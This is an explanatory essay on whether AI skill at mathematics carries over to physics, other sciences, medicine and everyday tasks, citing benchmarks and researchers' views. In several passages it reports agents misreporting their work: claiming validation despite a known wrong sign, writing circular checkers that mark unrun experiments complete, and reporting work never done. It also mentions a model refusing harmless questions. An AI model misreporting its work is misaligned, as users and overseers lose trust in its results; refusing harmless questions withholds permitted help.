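This would mean that the theory has no massless particles, even though the equations start from fields that, like light, have no mass. It would also explain why the strong force doesn't reach beyond the atomic nucleus. If the lightest particle has mass $m$, the influence of one point on another a distance $r$ away falls off roughly as $e^{-mr}$ (in suitable units), far faster than electric or gravitational forces do.

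At the beginning of December the mass gap problem was still open and still carried a million-dollar prize, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*. The proof that the committee accepted also covers only "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which contains the carriers of the force but no quarks for them to act on. OpenAI had also claimed results on quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, and on completions of the Standard Model of particle physics, according to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works. On November 25 the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

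Even a complete solution would change little in practice for physicists. Simulations long ago convinced them that the mass gap is real, and experiments at particle accelerators have confirmed the theory's predictions even without a proof that the theory exists.

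## What physics needs beyond calculation

A theory of physics can be consistent and still be false, whereas a theorem follows from its axioms whatever the universe is like. Physicists therefore have to find out which of the consistent theories is true of the world, a task mathematicians don't have. Calculation shows what each theory implies, but physicists can't choose between theories by calculation alone. This is the main reason to expect mastery of mathematics to carry over only partly to physics.

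### The orbit of Mercury

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, but by the 1880s astronomers knew that the orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the excess alone would take three million years to add up to a full turn. At least three theories could explain the excess.

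Urbain Le Verrier proposed in 1859 that something unseen, perhaps a planet, was pulling on Mercury from inside its orbit. This was a sensible guess. In 1846 he had predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found it close to where he said it would be. Another planet with the right mass and distance could produce the whole excess.

Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that the law of gravity was slightly wrong. Newton's force falls off with distance as $1/r^2$. If it fell off as $1/r^{2+d}$ instead, the angle from one closest approach to the next would be, for a nearly circular orbit,

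$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{1-d}}\approx 2\pi+\pi d,$$

so the orbit would advance by about $\pi d$ radians per revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, and 43 arcseconds is 0.000208 radians. This gives

$$d=\frac{0.000208}{415\,\pi}\approx 0.00000016,$$

which is the value Hall proposed.

Albert Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, gives a different formula for the advance per revolution:

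$$\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}.$$

Here $G$ is the strength of gravity, $M$ the mass of the Sun, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury, the formula also gives 43 arcseconds a century.

A perfect mathematician could derive all three results and still not know which theory to believe. There was some reason to prefer Einstein's even then, because he had nothing to adjust, while Hall could have chosen $d$ to fit almost any excess and Le Verrier could have chosen his planet's mass. But a theory with nothing to adjust can still match one number by luck.

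Other observations settled the matter. Under Hall's law, every orbit turns by the same extra angle per revolution, about 0.1 arcseconds. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit should turn an extra 139 arcseconds per century. By 1903 Ernest Brown's detailed theory of the Moon had ruled out so large an effect. Astronomers also photographed the sky around the Sun during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no planet that could account for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. At the eclipse of 1919, British expeditions measured how far the Sun bends passing starlight. General relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, twice the Newtonian figure. The expeditions got 1.98 and 1.61, with large uncertainties, and later measurements have confirmed Einstein's figure far more precisely.

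Physicists needed evidence from the world to choose the right theory, but they didn't always need a new experiment. Brown tested Hall's law with a better calculation and existing records of the Moon. An AI could have done the same without making new observations, if it had thought to use the Moon as a test.

### Whole research projects

Thinking of the Moon is a research skill that a set calculation doesn't test. Giving an agent a whole project is a better test. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a benchmark of 56 such projects from 42 physicists, each based on the contributor's own research. The subjects range from neutron stars to soldering. The original projects took about 270 days on average, and four of them led to papers in *Nature*.

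The agent receives a short brief, like one a professor might give a new group member. It has to find the relevant literature, choose a method, carry out the research and write a paper. To pass, its work must survive two checks. A program first tests the numerical results, sometimes on hidden cases. A second AI agent then checks the paper and the record of the work against a list of essential requirements written by the physicist.

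#### A chain of strontium atoms

One project concerns a row of strontium atoms in laser light. The laser can lift each atom into a highly excited state, but an excited atom makes it hard to excite its neighbour. As the frequency of the laser changes, the row switches from disorder to a pattern in which every other atom is excited. The agent has to find the frequency at which this happens in a very long row, but it can only experiment on a simulated device that holds up to three atoms. A physicist would do roughly the following:

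1. Calibrate the device, then use it to measure how the atoms affect one another.
2. Build a model from these measurements and simulate rows of up to about 30 atoms.
3. Calculate the strength $\sigma$ of the alternating pattern in the middle of rows of different lengths $L$.
4. Multiply $\sigma$ by a factor that cancels the effect of length at the transition. The curves for different lengths then cross close to the right frequency, and extrapolating the crossings gives the answer.

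The obvious factor from textbooks is $L^{1/8}$. But this row has free ends, and the correct factor is

$$\left[\sin\frac{\pi}{L+2}\right]^{-1/8}.$$

From length 7 to length 11, the textbook factor grows by 5.8% and the correct one by 4.6%, and this small difference moves the crossing.

GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts. It didn't calibrate the device, used more measurements than a real laboratory could afford, and mishandled the free ends. (The grading of this project also had faults, including an unclear assumption in the brief.)

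#### The results

You et al. gave 22 models three attempts at each of 56 projects, or 168 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 attempts (27.4%). It passed 25 projects at least once, but only eight all three times. GPT-6 Astra came second with 23.2%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

No physicist took the same test, so the results don't show that the best AI is about a quarter as good as a physicist. A person given the same one-page brief and ten-hour limit per attempt would probably fail most of the projects. The limit may not have mattered much for Opus, the leading model. Half of its attempts ended within about two hours and 95% within five and a half, usually because it treated the work as finished.

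The grading also makes the scores uncertain. The physicists checked all 168 attempts by an earlier run of Astra and found that nine failures should have been passes, which raised its score from 14.9% to 20.2%. They then corrected some of the projects and reran them. Nobody checked the other models' attempts as thoroughly. Using Opus as the grader barely changed Astra's total but raised Opus's own from 37 passes to 44. The requirements could also be too strict for people. You et al. had the AI grader mark the contributors' own papers where they were available. The papers averaged 96% for quality, but three of them failed a requirement that would have failed an agent.

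None of these problems is large enough to turn 27% into something close to 90%. But scores are rising quickly. Opus 5.5's predecessor, Opus 5, passed 9.5% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 7.1%.

### Why the agents failed

The physicists also recorded why Astra failed, sometimes giving several reasons for one attempt. Of its 143 failed attempts, 48% involved weak rigour, 34% poor physical intuition, 27% poor use of the literature and 26% failure to follow instructions. Wrong formulas and gaps in physics knowledge were less common.

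Astra can prove hard theorems, so it is surprising that it fails most often for lack of rigour. Its mistakes suggest an explanation, because it often checked its work with a test that relied on the same wrong assumption and so could not find the error. A proof checker like Lean doesn't rely on the model's assumptions. Developers train models largely on problems that come with an outside check of this kind, but in most physics projects the researcher has to invent one.

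In one project, Astra had to measure a cosmic distance using a faint regularity that sound waves in the early universe left in the positions of galaxies. Its programs always returned a precise distance, even for data without this regularity. An experienced researcher would have tested the programs on such data before trusting them. In a project on polymers, Astra kept a wrong sign in its model, adjusted other numbers to compensate and claimed to have validated the result, although it described the unresolved problem in an appendix.

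Poor intuition usually meant failing to identify what matters in practice. Astra correctly calculated the electric fields in a trap for charged atoms but didn't connect them with how atoms escape. In the soldering project, it missed practical dangers, such as excess solder causing a short circuit.

A project on magnetism most resembles the problem of Mercury. Astra's equations had several mathematically valid solutions, and it couldn't tell which were physically relevant. It still passed on all three attempts, because the requirements didn't depend on that choice. The test may therefore understate this weakness.

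### Why the two scores are hard to compare

The same five models took both this test and the collection of 50 theoretical calculations in which Astra had got all but one right:

| Model | Set calculations (with web search) | Projects, numerical results only | Projects, full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 8% | 0% |
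| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 11% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 7% | 4% |

Badly written papers don't fully explain the drop, since even Opus got all the numerical results right in less than half of its attempts. But the two tests differ in many ways. The calculations are all theoretical, while the projects include experiments, imaging and engineering. A project also requires getting everything right in the same attempt, not just one answer.

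A rough calculation shows how much that last difference could matter. The contributors reported more than 8,000 hours of research in total, or about 18 working days per project, and a typical set calculation takes an expert a day. If a project were simply 18 such calculations in a row, an agent that got each one right 98% of the time would finish with the right results in

$$0.98^{18}\approx 70\%$$

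of attempts. Astra managed 39%, which suggests that projects contain something harder than calculation. But 98% comes from only 50 problems. If Astra's true rate is 95%, which is well within the uncertainty, the same formula gives $0.95^{18}\approx 40\%$, and small errors would explain the whole drop.

So the scores alone can't show that calculation and research require different abilities. The audit is better evidence because the physicists read the record of each attempt and mostly didn't find slips in calculation.

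### Open problems in physics

The agents might have failed because the projects were long and practical, rather than because they were physics. Another benchmark, *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), partly separates these explanations. It contains 82 unsolved problems from the literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem, and four AI models judged the solutions. Astra did best, and the judges on average credited it with solving 14% of the problems.

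According to one of the judges, Astra solved eight of the physics problems but only one of the mathematics problems. The mathematics problems are harder, so these counts don't show that Astra is better at physics. Li and colleagues chose problems whose solutions would be fairly easy to check, which in mathematics favoured famous conjectures, including Goldbach's from 1742. Many of the physics problems ask for an extension of a recent construction, and several are mostly mathematics.

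A question about ice is a good example. In ice, every water molecule has four neighbours and there is one hydrogen atom on each link. At every molecule, two of the four hydrogens sit close and two sit far away. In 1935 the chemist Linus Pauling estimated that each additional molecule multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3/2. For a network in which every point has $d$ neighbours, the same reasoning gives

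$$\binom{d}{d/2}\,2^{-d/2},$$

which is $6/4$ when $d=4$. The open question was whether Pauling's estimate becomes exact as $d$ grows, however large the network is. Astra gave a proof that the error shrinks at least as fast as $(\log d/d)^{1/3}$, up to a constant, and all four judges accepted it.

A physicist would value this result, but deriving it doesn't require knowing anything about real ice. The result supports the view that AI can do original work in physics once somebody has turned the question into mathematics. The evidence is weaker than for the Lean proofs, because no human expert confirmed the solutions and the judges disagreed about several of them.

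The benchmark contains another circular check. On a counting problem, Kimi K3 compared its method with a brute-force count, and the two counts agreed because both used the same wrong convention.

### What experiments can tell a machine

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) compares mathematics with chess. Both have formal rules, so he thinks machines that are good at applying rules were always going to do well at them. The other sciences, he says, deal with a "very messy physical world". Even Einstein's theories depended on years of work by people who got stable readings from instruments made of metal, glass and wire. Frank accepts that AI can help design experiments, but says it can't anticipate what a new one will show. He adds that most of what scientists study, from mountains to societies, doesn't follow from axioms, so people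 have to encounter it before they can explain it.

The comparison with chess is the weakest part of this argument, because blindly applying the rules would never lead to most proofs. His point about experiments doesn't need the comparison and is correct, since there would be no reason to do an experiment if anyone could work out its result in advance.

But this limits people as much as machines. Einstein didn't measure Mercury's orbit himself; he used a figure from astronomers, which a model can also read. Frank's argument shows that pure thought isn't enough for physics, but not that AI can't do physics. The practical question is how much contact with the world AI can get, and there are several ways to provide it.

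Simulation is the easiest part. According to Physics Today's *Physics, AI, and the future of discovery*, a tenth of all open supercomputing resources in the United States goes to solving the equations of the strong nuclear force. Physicists now also use a kind of generative AI to calculate the properties of light elements from these equations. A simulation can replace an experiment when the underlying laws are known, but it can't reveal that those laws are wrong. A simulation of the solar system based on Newton's laws would never produce the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, however long it ran.

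Existing data can reveal this, as the records of the Moon did for Hall's law. Astronomers and particle physicists have collected far more data than they have had time to examine. Agents already do some of this work well. In FrontierPhysics, Astra passed all three attempts at a project on turbulence in the solar wind. In a search for cosmic sources of neutrinos, it built the analysis correctly every time, though two attempts failed because the programs mishandled files and tables. However, researchers can only answer a question from an archive if an instrument happened to record the relevant data. To test the bending of starlight, for example, people had to go and take photographs because no suitable ones existed.

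AI can also propose new instruments. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, reports experimental layouts that outperform human designs. A computer can search for these because the laws of optics are known well enough to score a layout by simulation before anyone builds it. Good designs may seem strange to physicists, who tend to prefer symmetrical ones. But inventing a better detector for a known effect is easier than deciding which unknown effect to look for.

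Finally, an agent can run the equipment itself. You et al. cite work on an automated laboratory where language models help plan how to make lithium compounds, and on agents that operate a microscope sensitive enough to detect single atoms. If an experiment takes an hour and costs little, an agent can learn from hundreds of failures. This works much less well for an eclipse, a space telescope or a particle collider, where a single measurement may take years and require government funding.

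Frank's objection is therefore strongest for the large, slow parts of physics. The soldering and ion-trap projects also give some support to his claim that AI is bad at understanding context. But scores on such projects are rising, so this limit may not be permanent.

### How far behind physicists think AI is

The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed in the autumn of 2026 agreed that AI was changing their work, but disagreed about how much would be left for people to do. He thinks physics may not follow the path of mathematics, because experiments tie it to the real world and its biggest questions are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help. AI may even let physicists calculate less and think more about concepts, at least for a while.

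Matthew Schwartz of Harvard expects the fastest change. In Huxiu's retelling of his interview, he counted about 20 sessions running on his computer at the time, each with 10 to 20 agents. He was confident that by the summer of 2027 AI would do most of the creative steps and write entire papers on its own. He expected that a year later people wouldn't be able to follow what it was doing.

*Vibe physics*, an earlier account by Schwartz, describes how he guided Claude through a project that took more than 110 drafts. He found Claude fast and tireless, but sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy. He wrote that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet", though he thought even this much had been impossible three months before. FrontierPhysics gives some support to his impression of rapid progress, since pass rates have roughly tripled between recent models, but the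 best model still fails about three in four projects.

Scott Aaronson told Kagan-Kans that some physicists he knows put physics six to twelve months behind mathematics. He attributed the delay to the lack of self-contained checks in physics. Such a delay would end once developers found substitutes for those checks. Suvrat Raju expected AI to continue doing the calculating and people the thinking for at least a few months, and said he didn't know what would happen after that.

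Others think people will keep an essential part of the work. In a discussion reported by Physics World, a physicist named Ginsberg replied to Schwartz that asking questions is the essence of good physics and still entirely a human job. Ginsberg argued that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus.

The second claim is too strong. OpenAI's model contradicted what most experts had believed for decades when it disproved Erdős's conjecture about points in a plane. The claim about questions is more plausible, though it describes how people used AI in 2026 more than what AI could do.

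Even deciding what counts as a good question is difficult. In *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), the 4gravitons blogger, who knows the field from inside, doubts the common picture in which AI does what theoretical physics was always supposed to do, such as solving quantum gravity, because "the best research is not obvious". Physicists' topics and tastes strongly influence what the field works on, and a machine that is better at reaching goals wouldn't settle the disagreement about which ones are worth pursuing.

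### Quantum gravity

Quantum gravity is the hardest case for everyone in this debate. General relativity describes gravity, and quantum mechanics describes the other forces, but the two conflict in extreme places such as black holes. Physicists want a single theory that covers both, and string theory is the best-known candidate. By a common estimate, it allows about $10^{500}$ possible universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them.

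No experiment can currently settle the matter. To see the quantum effects of gravity directly, a particle collider would need about $10^{15}$ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. With the same magnets, its radius would have to grow in proportion. The present machine has a radius of 4.3 kilometres, so the new one would need

$$4.3\times10^{15}\ \text{km}\approx 450\ \text{light-years}.$$

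Cheaper experiments may help a little. Physicists have proposed testing whether gravity can entangle two tiny objects in a laboratory. A positive result would be strong evidence that gravity is a quantum force, but it wouldn't show which theory of quantum gravity is right.

A proof can't settle which theory of quantum gravity is right either. The Riemann hypothesis has an agreed statement, and even Yang–Mills theory has an accepted list of axioms. But Daniel Harlow of MIT told Kagan-Kans that nobody can produce a machine-checked certificate that a theory of quantum gravity is the right one, because it isn't clear what the rules are.

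#### A proposal and a reply

A proposal from late November 2026 showed how far mathematics can get without experiments. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) sets out a new way to apply quantum mechanics to gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, worked out several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over some months, using about 400 million tokens, according to Huxiu. Some people on social media claimed that AI had found the theory of everything.

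The proposal concerns a "causal diamond". Take two events, such as a clock striking noon and then striking one. The diamond is made up of every place and time that a signal could pass through after leaving the first event and before reaching the second. Ordinary quantum field theory gives such a region infinitely many independent states. Black holes suggest that this is wrong, because their entropy is finite and proportional to their surface area $A$:

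$$S=\frac{A}{4G\hbar},$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant, in units where the speed of light is 1. Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many states, and that this follows from gravity itself without assuming a smallest possible length.

His argument uses a kind of clock that measures time along a light ray, from near the start of the diamond to its widest part. Gravitational waves delay the ray. A limit on the clock's reading therefore limits both the area of the diamond and the waves inside it. He argues that only finitely many states fit within these limits. He also recovers the entropy formula, a known small correction to it, and Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

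Six days after the date on the paper, Mogni (2026) replied in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*. Mogni accepts the aim but argues that Chandrasekaran still has to show that at least one state satisfies the limit on the clock, and that there aren't infinitely many such states.

Christopher Mogni tests the first step in a simplified version of the theory, with weak waves on a round background. Consider two wave patterns that each occupy a short stretch of the ray of width $h$. By the uncertainty principle, they can't both be perfectly still, and their combined fluctuations grow as the stretch gets shorter. If $q$ is the average of the quantity that produces the delay, then for small $h$

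$$q\geq\frac{C}{h}$$

for some positive constant $C$. Space in this theory has no smallest length, so $h$ can be as small as one likes. The delay then exceeds any limit in every state, and no states are left. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory escapes this result.

Physicists often deal with such infinities by subtracting the fluctuations of empty space. But Mogni shows that, under standard assumptions, a clock corrected this way would allow infinitely many states for any limit above its lowest possible reading. On the second step, Mogni finds that a sum in Chandrasekaran's argument is finite only if the number of states is finite. Without an independent reason to believe the sum is finite, the argument is circular.

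This exchange is evidence that some things can be checked in quantum gravity. A theory has to be consistent and reproduce what physicists already know about black holes and ordinary gravity. Mathematics can test both, and here it exposed serious gaps within a week. AI should be very useful for this, both in developing proposals and in looking for their flaws.

These tests are too weak to determine which theory is right, though. String theory and its main rival, loop quantum gravity, can both reproduce the entropy formula for some black holes. In loop quantum gravity, physicists usually do this by choosing the value of a free parameter, as Hall did for Mercury. Huxiu points out that AI could generate many consistent theories that nobody can test. The more of them it generates, the weaker consistency becomes as evidence for any one of them.

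AI could still help by finding a measurable consequence of a theory, perhaps one that existing data could test. If no such consequence is within reach, better mathematics won't solve the problem. Andreas Karch told Kagan-Kans that physicists have plenty of ideas about quantum gravity but lack experiments.

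## Whether the skill reaches other sciences and work without clear answers

Most intellectual work is further from mathematics than physics is, but AI's test results in 2026 don't get steadily worse with that distance. If they did, AI would be worse at chemistry than at physics, worse again at medicine, and worst at law, business and daily life.

Whether mathematical skill carries over to a job seems to depend more on what the job involves than on its subject. A person solving a set problem in mathematics only has to reason. A doctor also reasons, when working out which disease would explain a set of test results, but first has to choose what to ask the patient and which tests to order. And if a treatment offers six more months of life, most of them in hospital, somebody has to decide whether that is worth having.

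### Biology, chemistry and other sciences

In August 2026 the Terminal-Bench team, led by researchers at Stanford, released a benchmark of 70 tasks that scientists had contributed from their own work. In one task, the agent has to identify the types of cell in images of melanoma tumours, trace the edges of the tumours, and measure how close immune cells had come in patients who did and didn't respond to treatment. In another, it sorts 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written instructions. Programs check the results.

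Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, the public leaderboard, gives these success rates for two successive models from each of two companies, in per cent:

| Field | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 (July) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 25.5 | 76.5 | 31.4 | 80.4 |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 20.8 | 79.2 |
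| Engineering | 9 | 29.6 | 63.0 | 14.8 | 70.4 |
| Life sciences | 19 | 29.8 | 54.4 | 17.5 | 59.6 |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| All | 70 | 30.0 | 63.3 | 22.4 | 68.1 |

Both September models did best in mathematics, but Opus 5 had done worst in it, so the order of the fields varies between models. The order also depends on the choice of tasks, because reviewers had kept those that were hard for the July models.

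From Sol to Astra, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose by 49 points in mathematics, 42 in the life sciences and 58 in the Earth sciences. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose by 51 points in mathematics but only 25 in the life sciences and 17 in the Earth sciences. Neither result shows that better mathematics caused the other gains.

The differences between fields are also less certain than they look. Each agent tried every task three times, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If they always did, the 21-point gap between Astra's scores in mathematics and the life sciences would have a standard error of about 15 points.

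The lead of mathematics over science is clearer on purely mathematical tests. The Next Web (2026), citing OpenAI's figures, reports that Sol scored 83.0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 22.4% on a benchmark of scientific workflows, while Astra scored 97.6% and 64.6%. The gap between the two scores shrank from 61 points to 33 in two months, partly because the mathematics score had little room left to rise.

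An earlier test suggests that the form of a question matters at least as much as the science it comes from. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% on problems in the style of school olympiads and 25% on pieces of real research. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2, but its drop came from moving from contest problems to research, since both sets covered the same three sciences.

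In all these tests, somebody else has chosen the question, and the agent usually starts with the data it needs. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that an agent could have thought of photographing the tumours. The Terminal-Bench team wants agents to do the long technical work so that scientists have more time to define questions, form hypotheses and interpret results.

### Carrying out a scientist's idea

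Choosing experiments is closer to scientists' daily work. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and stated the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents then received each original paper, its code and data, and the proposed follow-up. They had to do the research and write the new paper, with no time limit.

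One of the original papers, from computational chemistry, describes a neural network that predicts the energy of a molecule as a sum of contributions:

$$E=E_0+E_1+E_2+\dots$$

Each contribution is normally smaller than the one before, and if the contributions don't shrink, the prediction is suspect. The scientist wanted a paper that used this warning sign to find the kinds of molecule on which the network fails and to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. About half of the 15 ideas are exploratory in this way, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question. It can run all the experiments on a computer.

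The conditions form two lists. The integrity list covers anything that would make a paper untrustworthy, such as a number that doesn't match the experiment's record. The direction list covers what the paper has to establish and the files that must come with it. The agents could read both lists before they started.

None of the 135 papers met every condition. GPT-6 Astra came closest, passing 97.8% of the integrity items and 83.6% of the direction items. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% and 80.0%.

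The zero exaggerates how bad the papers were. If an agent meets each of 20 independent conditions 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 in only

$$0.84^{20}\approx 3\%$$

of its papers, so it would probably produce no valid paper in 15 attempts. The most common failure was also rather bureaucratic. In 128 papers, a required file or record was missing or inadequate, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments. Plenty of human scientists would fail on that, and none took the test. Only 83 papers missed the scientific targets, including nine of Astra's 15.

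The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had never done. Eleven of Astra's papers passed every integrity check, compared with six by GPT-5.6 Sol, four by Opus 5.5 and none by the other six agents. Astra was also the grader, so its lead deserves a little suspicion.

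Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its program ran them at only one. The model then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that same program, so the checker marked all 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Agents made the same kind of circular check in the physics projects, so the weakness isn't limited to physics.

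In 34 attempts the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its method had missed the sample-efficiency target and done worse on all three new materials, but wrote up these results instead of trying another method. Although a scientist might reasonably publish a negative result, this agent had no deadline and its task was to find a method that worked.

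Daniel Litt had wondered whether time might be the only thing a model lacks for deep research. Here, an agent's longer runs got no better marks than its shorter ones. This is only weak evidence against his idea, because agents may have spent longer on the harder papers, and typical runs lasted hours rather than months.

### Medical diagnosis

Medicine is much further from proof than computational chemistry is, but AI has beaten doctors at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the result in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses before choosing one.

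The researchers tested the system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Park (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that general physicians got 22% right from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

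The comparison on the very hard cases is somewhat unfair to doctors. Park relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or whole teams normally handle such cases, while the doctors in the study were general practitioners and internists. The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the AI's lead was smaller but still large.

All the cases were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulations did not establish what would happen to patients. Patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie, and a doctor can notice that someone is out of breath after walking from the waiting room. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show how much of the advantage remains with real patients.

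The study shows more than an exam would, because the system had to choose which facts to gather. The Chinese news site IT Home reports that its costs were a half or a third of the doctors'. But someone had already examined and diagnosed these patients, so each case had an answer, and the facts that led to it were available on request. A biologist studying a disease that nobody understands can't count on there being an answer or on the facts needed to find it being available.

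According to IT Home, the study's data show that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and Microsoft's way of organising them added to it. The best results came from the general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is good evidence that a system needn't be a medical specialist to diagnose well. But these models were also trained on a great deal of medical text, so the results don't show that practice in mathematics made them better at diagnosis.

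### Law and business

Scores on professional work are lower, but they don't get worse with distance from mathematics either. On benchmarks listed by Snorkel AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, the best agent passed 46.0% of legal tasks, 30.5% of insurance underwriting tasks and 25.1% of financial tasks that involve finding evidence and following regulations. Building financial models in spreadsheets is far more like mathematics than a legal dispute is, but the best score on that was only 15.8%, by GPT-6 Astra.

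The best agent also scored low on a software benchmark of changes to several files at once, passing only 16.6% of the tasks, even though a program can test code automatically. Designers can make a benchmark in any field as hard as they like, so scores of 46% in law and 16% in spreadsheets don't show that AI is better at law. For the same reason, a list of scores like this one can't show the effect of having checkable answers.

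In underwriting, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 came within a tenth of a point of the leader, Grok 4.7, even though GLM had solved only 8% of the scientific tasks. Snorkel AI lists only the top three models, which don't include Astra, so it is unclear whether Astra scored lower or was never tested. If it scored lower, underwriting would be an exception to the common factor that usually makes a model's scores on different tests rise together.

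Many of these tasks require an agent to piece together evidence from scattered and incomplete records. A mathematician can usually assume that the problem statement includes everything needed to solve it, but an underwriter has to notice when a document is missing and decide whether to ask for it or price the risk without it.

### Questions that most people find easy

Many everyday questions are easier than any of this. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, tests some of them. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

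To find such questions, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) starts with ones that at least one of five models from the spring had got wrong. Each of the 136 starting questions has three close variants, for 544 in all. The paper tests 18 models without tools, six times on every question.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score counts a set only if a model answers each of its four versions correctly on all four tries. The five averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%.

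If a model that is right 97.8% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only

$$0.978^{16}\approx 70\%$$

of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its mistakes weren't random. It failed about 11 of the 544 questions practically every time and hardly ever slipped on the rest. Other models were less steady. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try but met the stricter standard on only 63.0% of the sets, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

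Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the starting questions right even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that more than one of its four raters missed. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would answer all four questions in a set correctly only 68% of the time. The raters didn't see the variants or repeat the questions, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the best models are less reliable than an ordinary person.

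The models and the human raters made different mistakes, though. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, most often because they misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. The human raters did best on vision and worst on mathematical and logical questions. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the types that people did better on.

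A model that can prove a hard theorem may still miscount mugs, which we wouldn't expect of a person. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, so their test makes AI's abilities look more uneven than a random sample of everyday questions would.

The vision errors also fit the training experiments, which suggested that practice in mathematics mainly teaches a model to work carefully and at length. When Kelly and colleagues made Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason less, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. If a model hasn't seen that one mug is partly behind another, thinking for longer won't help much. That matters in science too, because scientists gather many facts by looking through microscopes and at the bench.

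The gap is small and shrinking. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a strict score of 83.4%, and the version that followed in November scored nine points higher. In the spring of 2026, learning to cope with an unfamiliar environment looked like a much larger gap, because the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Within half a year, sceptics could no longer rely on that weakness, since GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% by September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

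### Deciding what to want

A better model can close a gap in seeing or reasoning, but some people think another gap would remain however good AI became at both. In *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, written soon after the unit-distance disproof, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski objects to the idea that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning will also master intelligence. He points out that Enlightenment thinkers had a similar hope for law and politics, and that it failed.

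His best example is the Prussian Code, which came into force in 1794. Its drafters wanted a logical structure that would cover every legal situation, and they wrote more than 17,000 articles. But they left technical terms undefined, so readers often had to look them up in the Roman law that the code was supposed to replace. Many situations also fell outside the articles. Judges were not allowed to rely on earlier decisions, so they had to interpret the law themselves.

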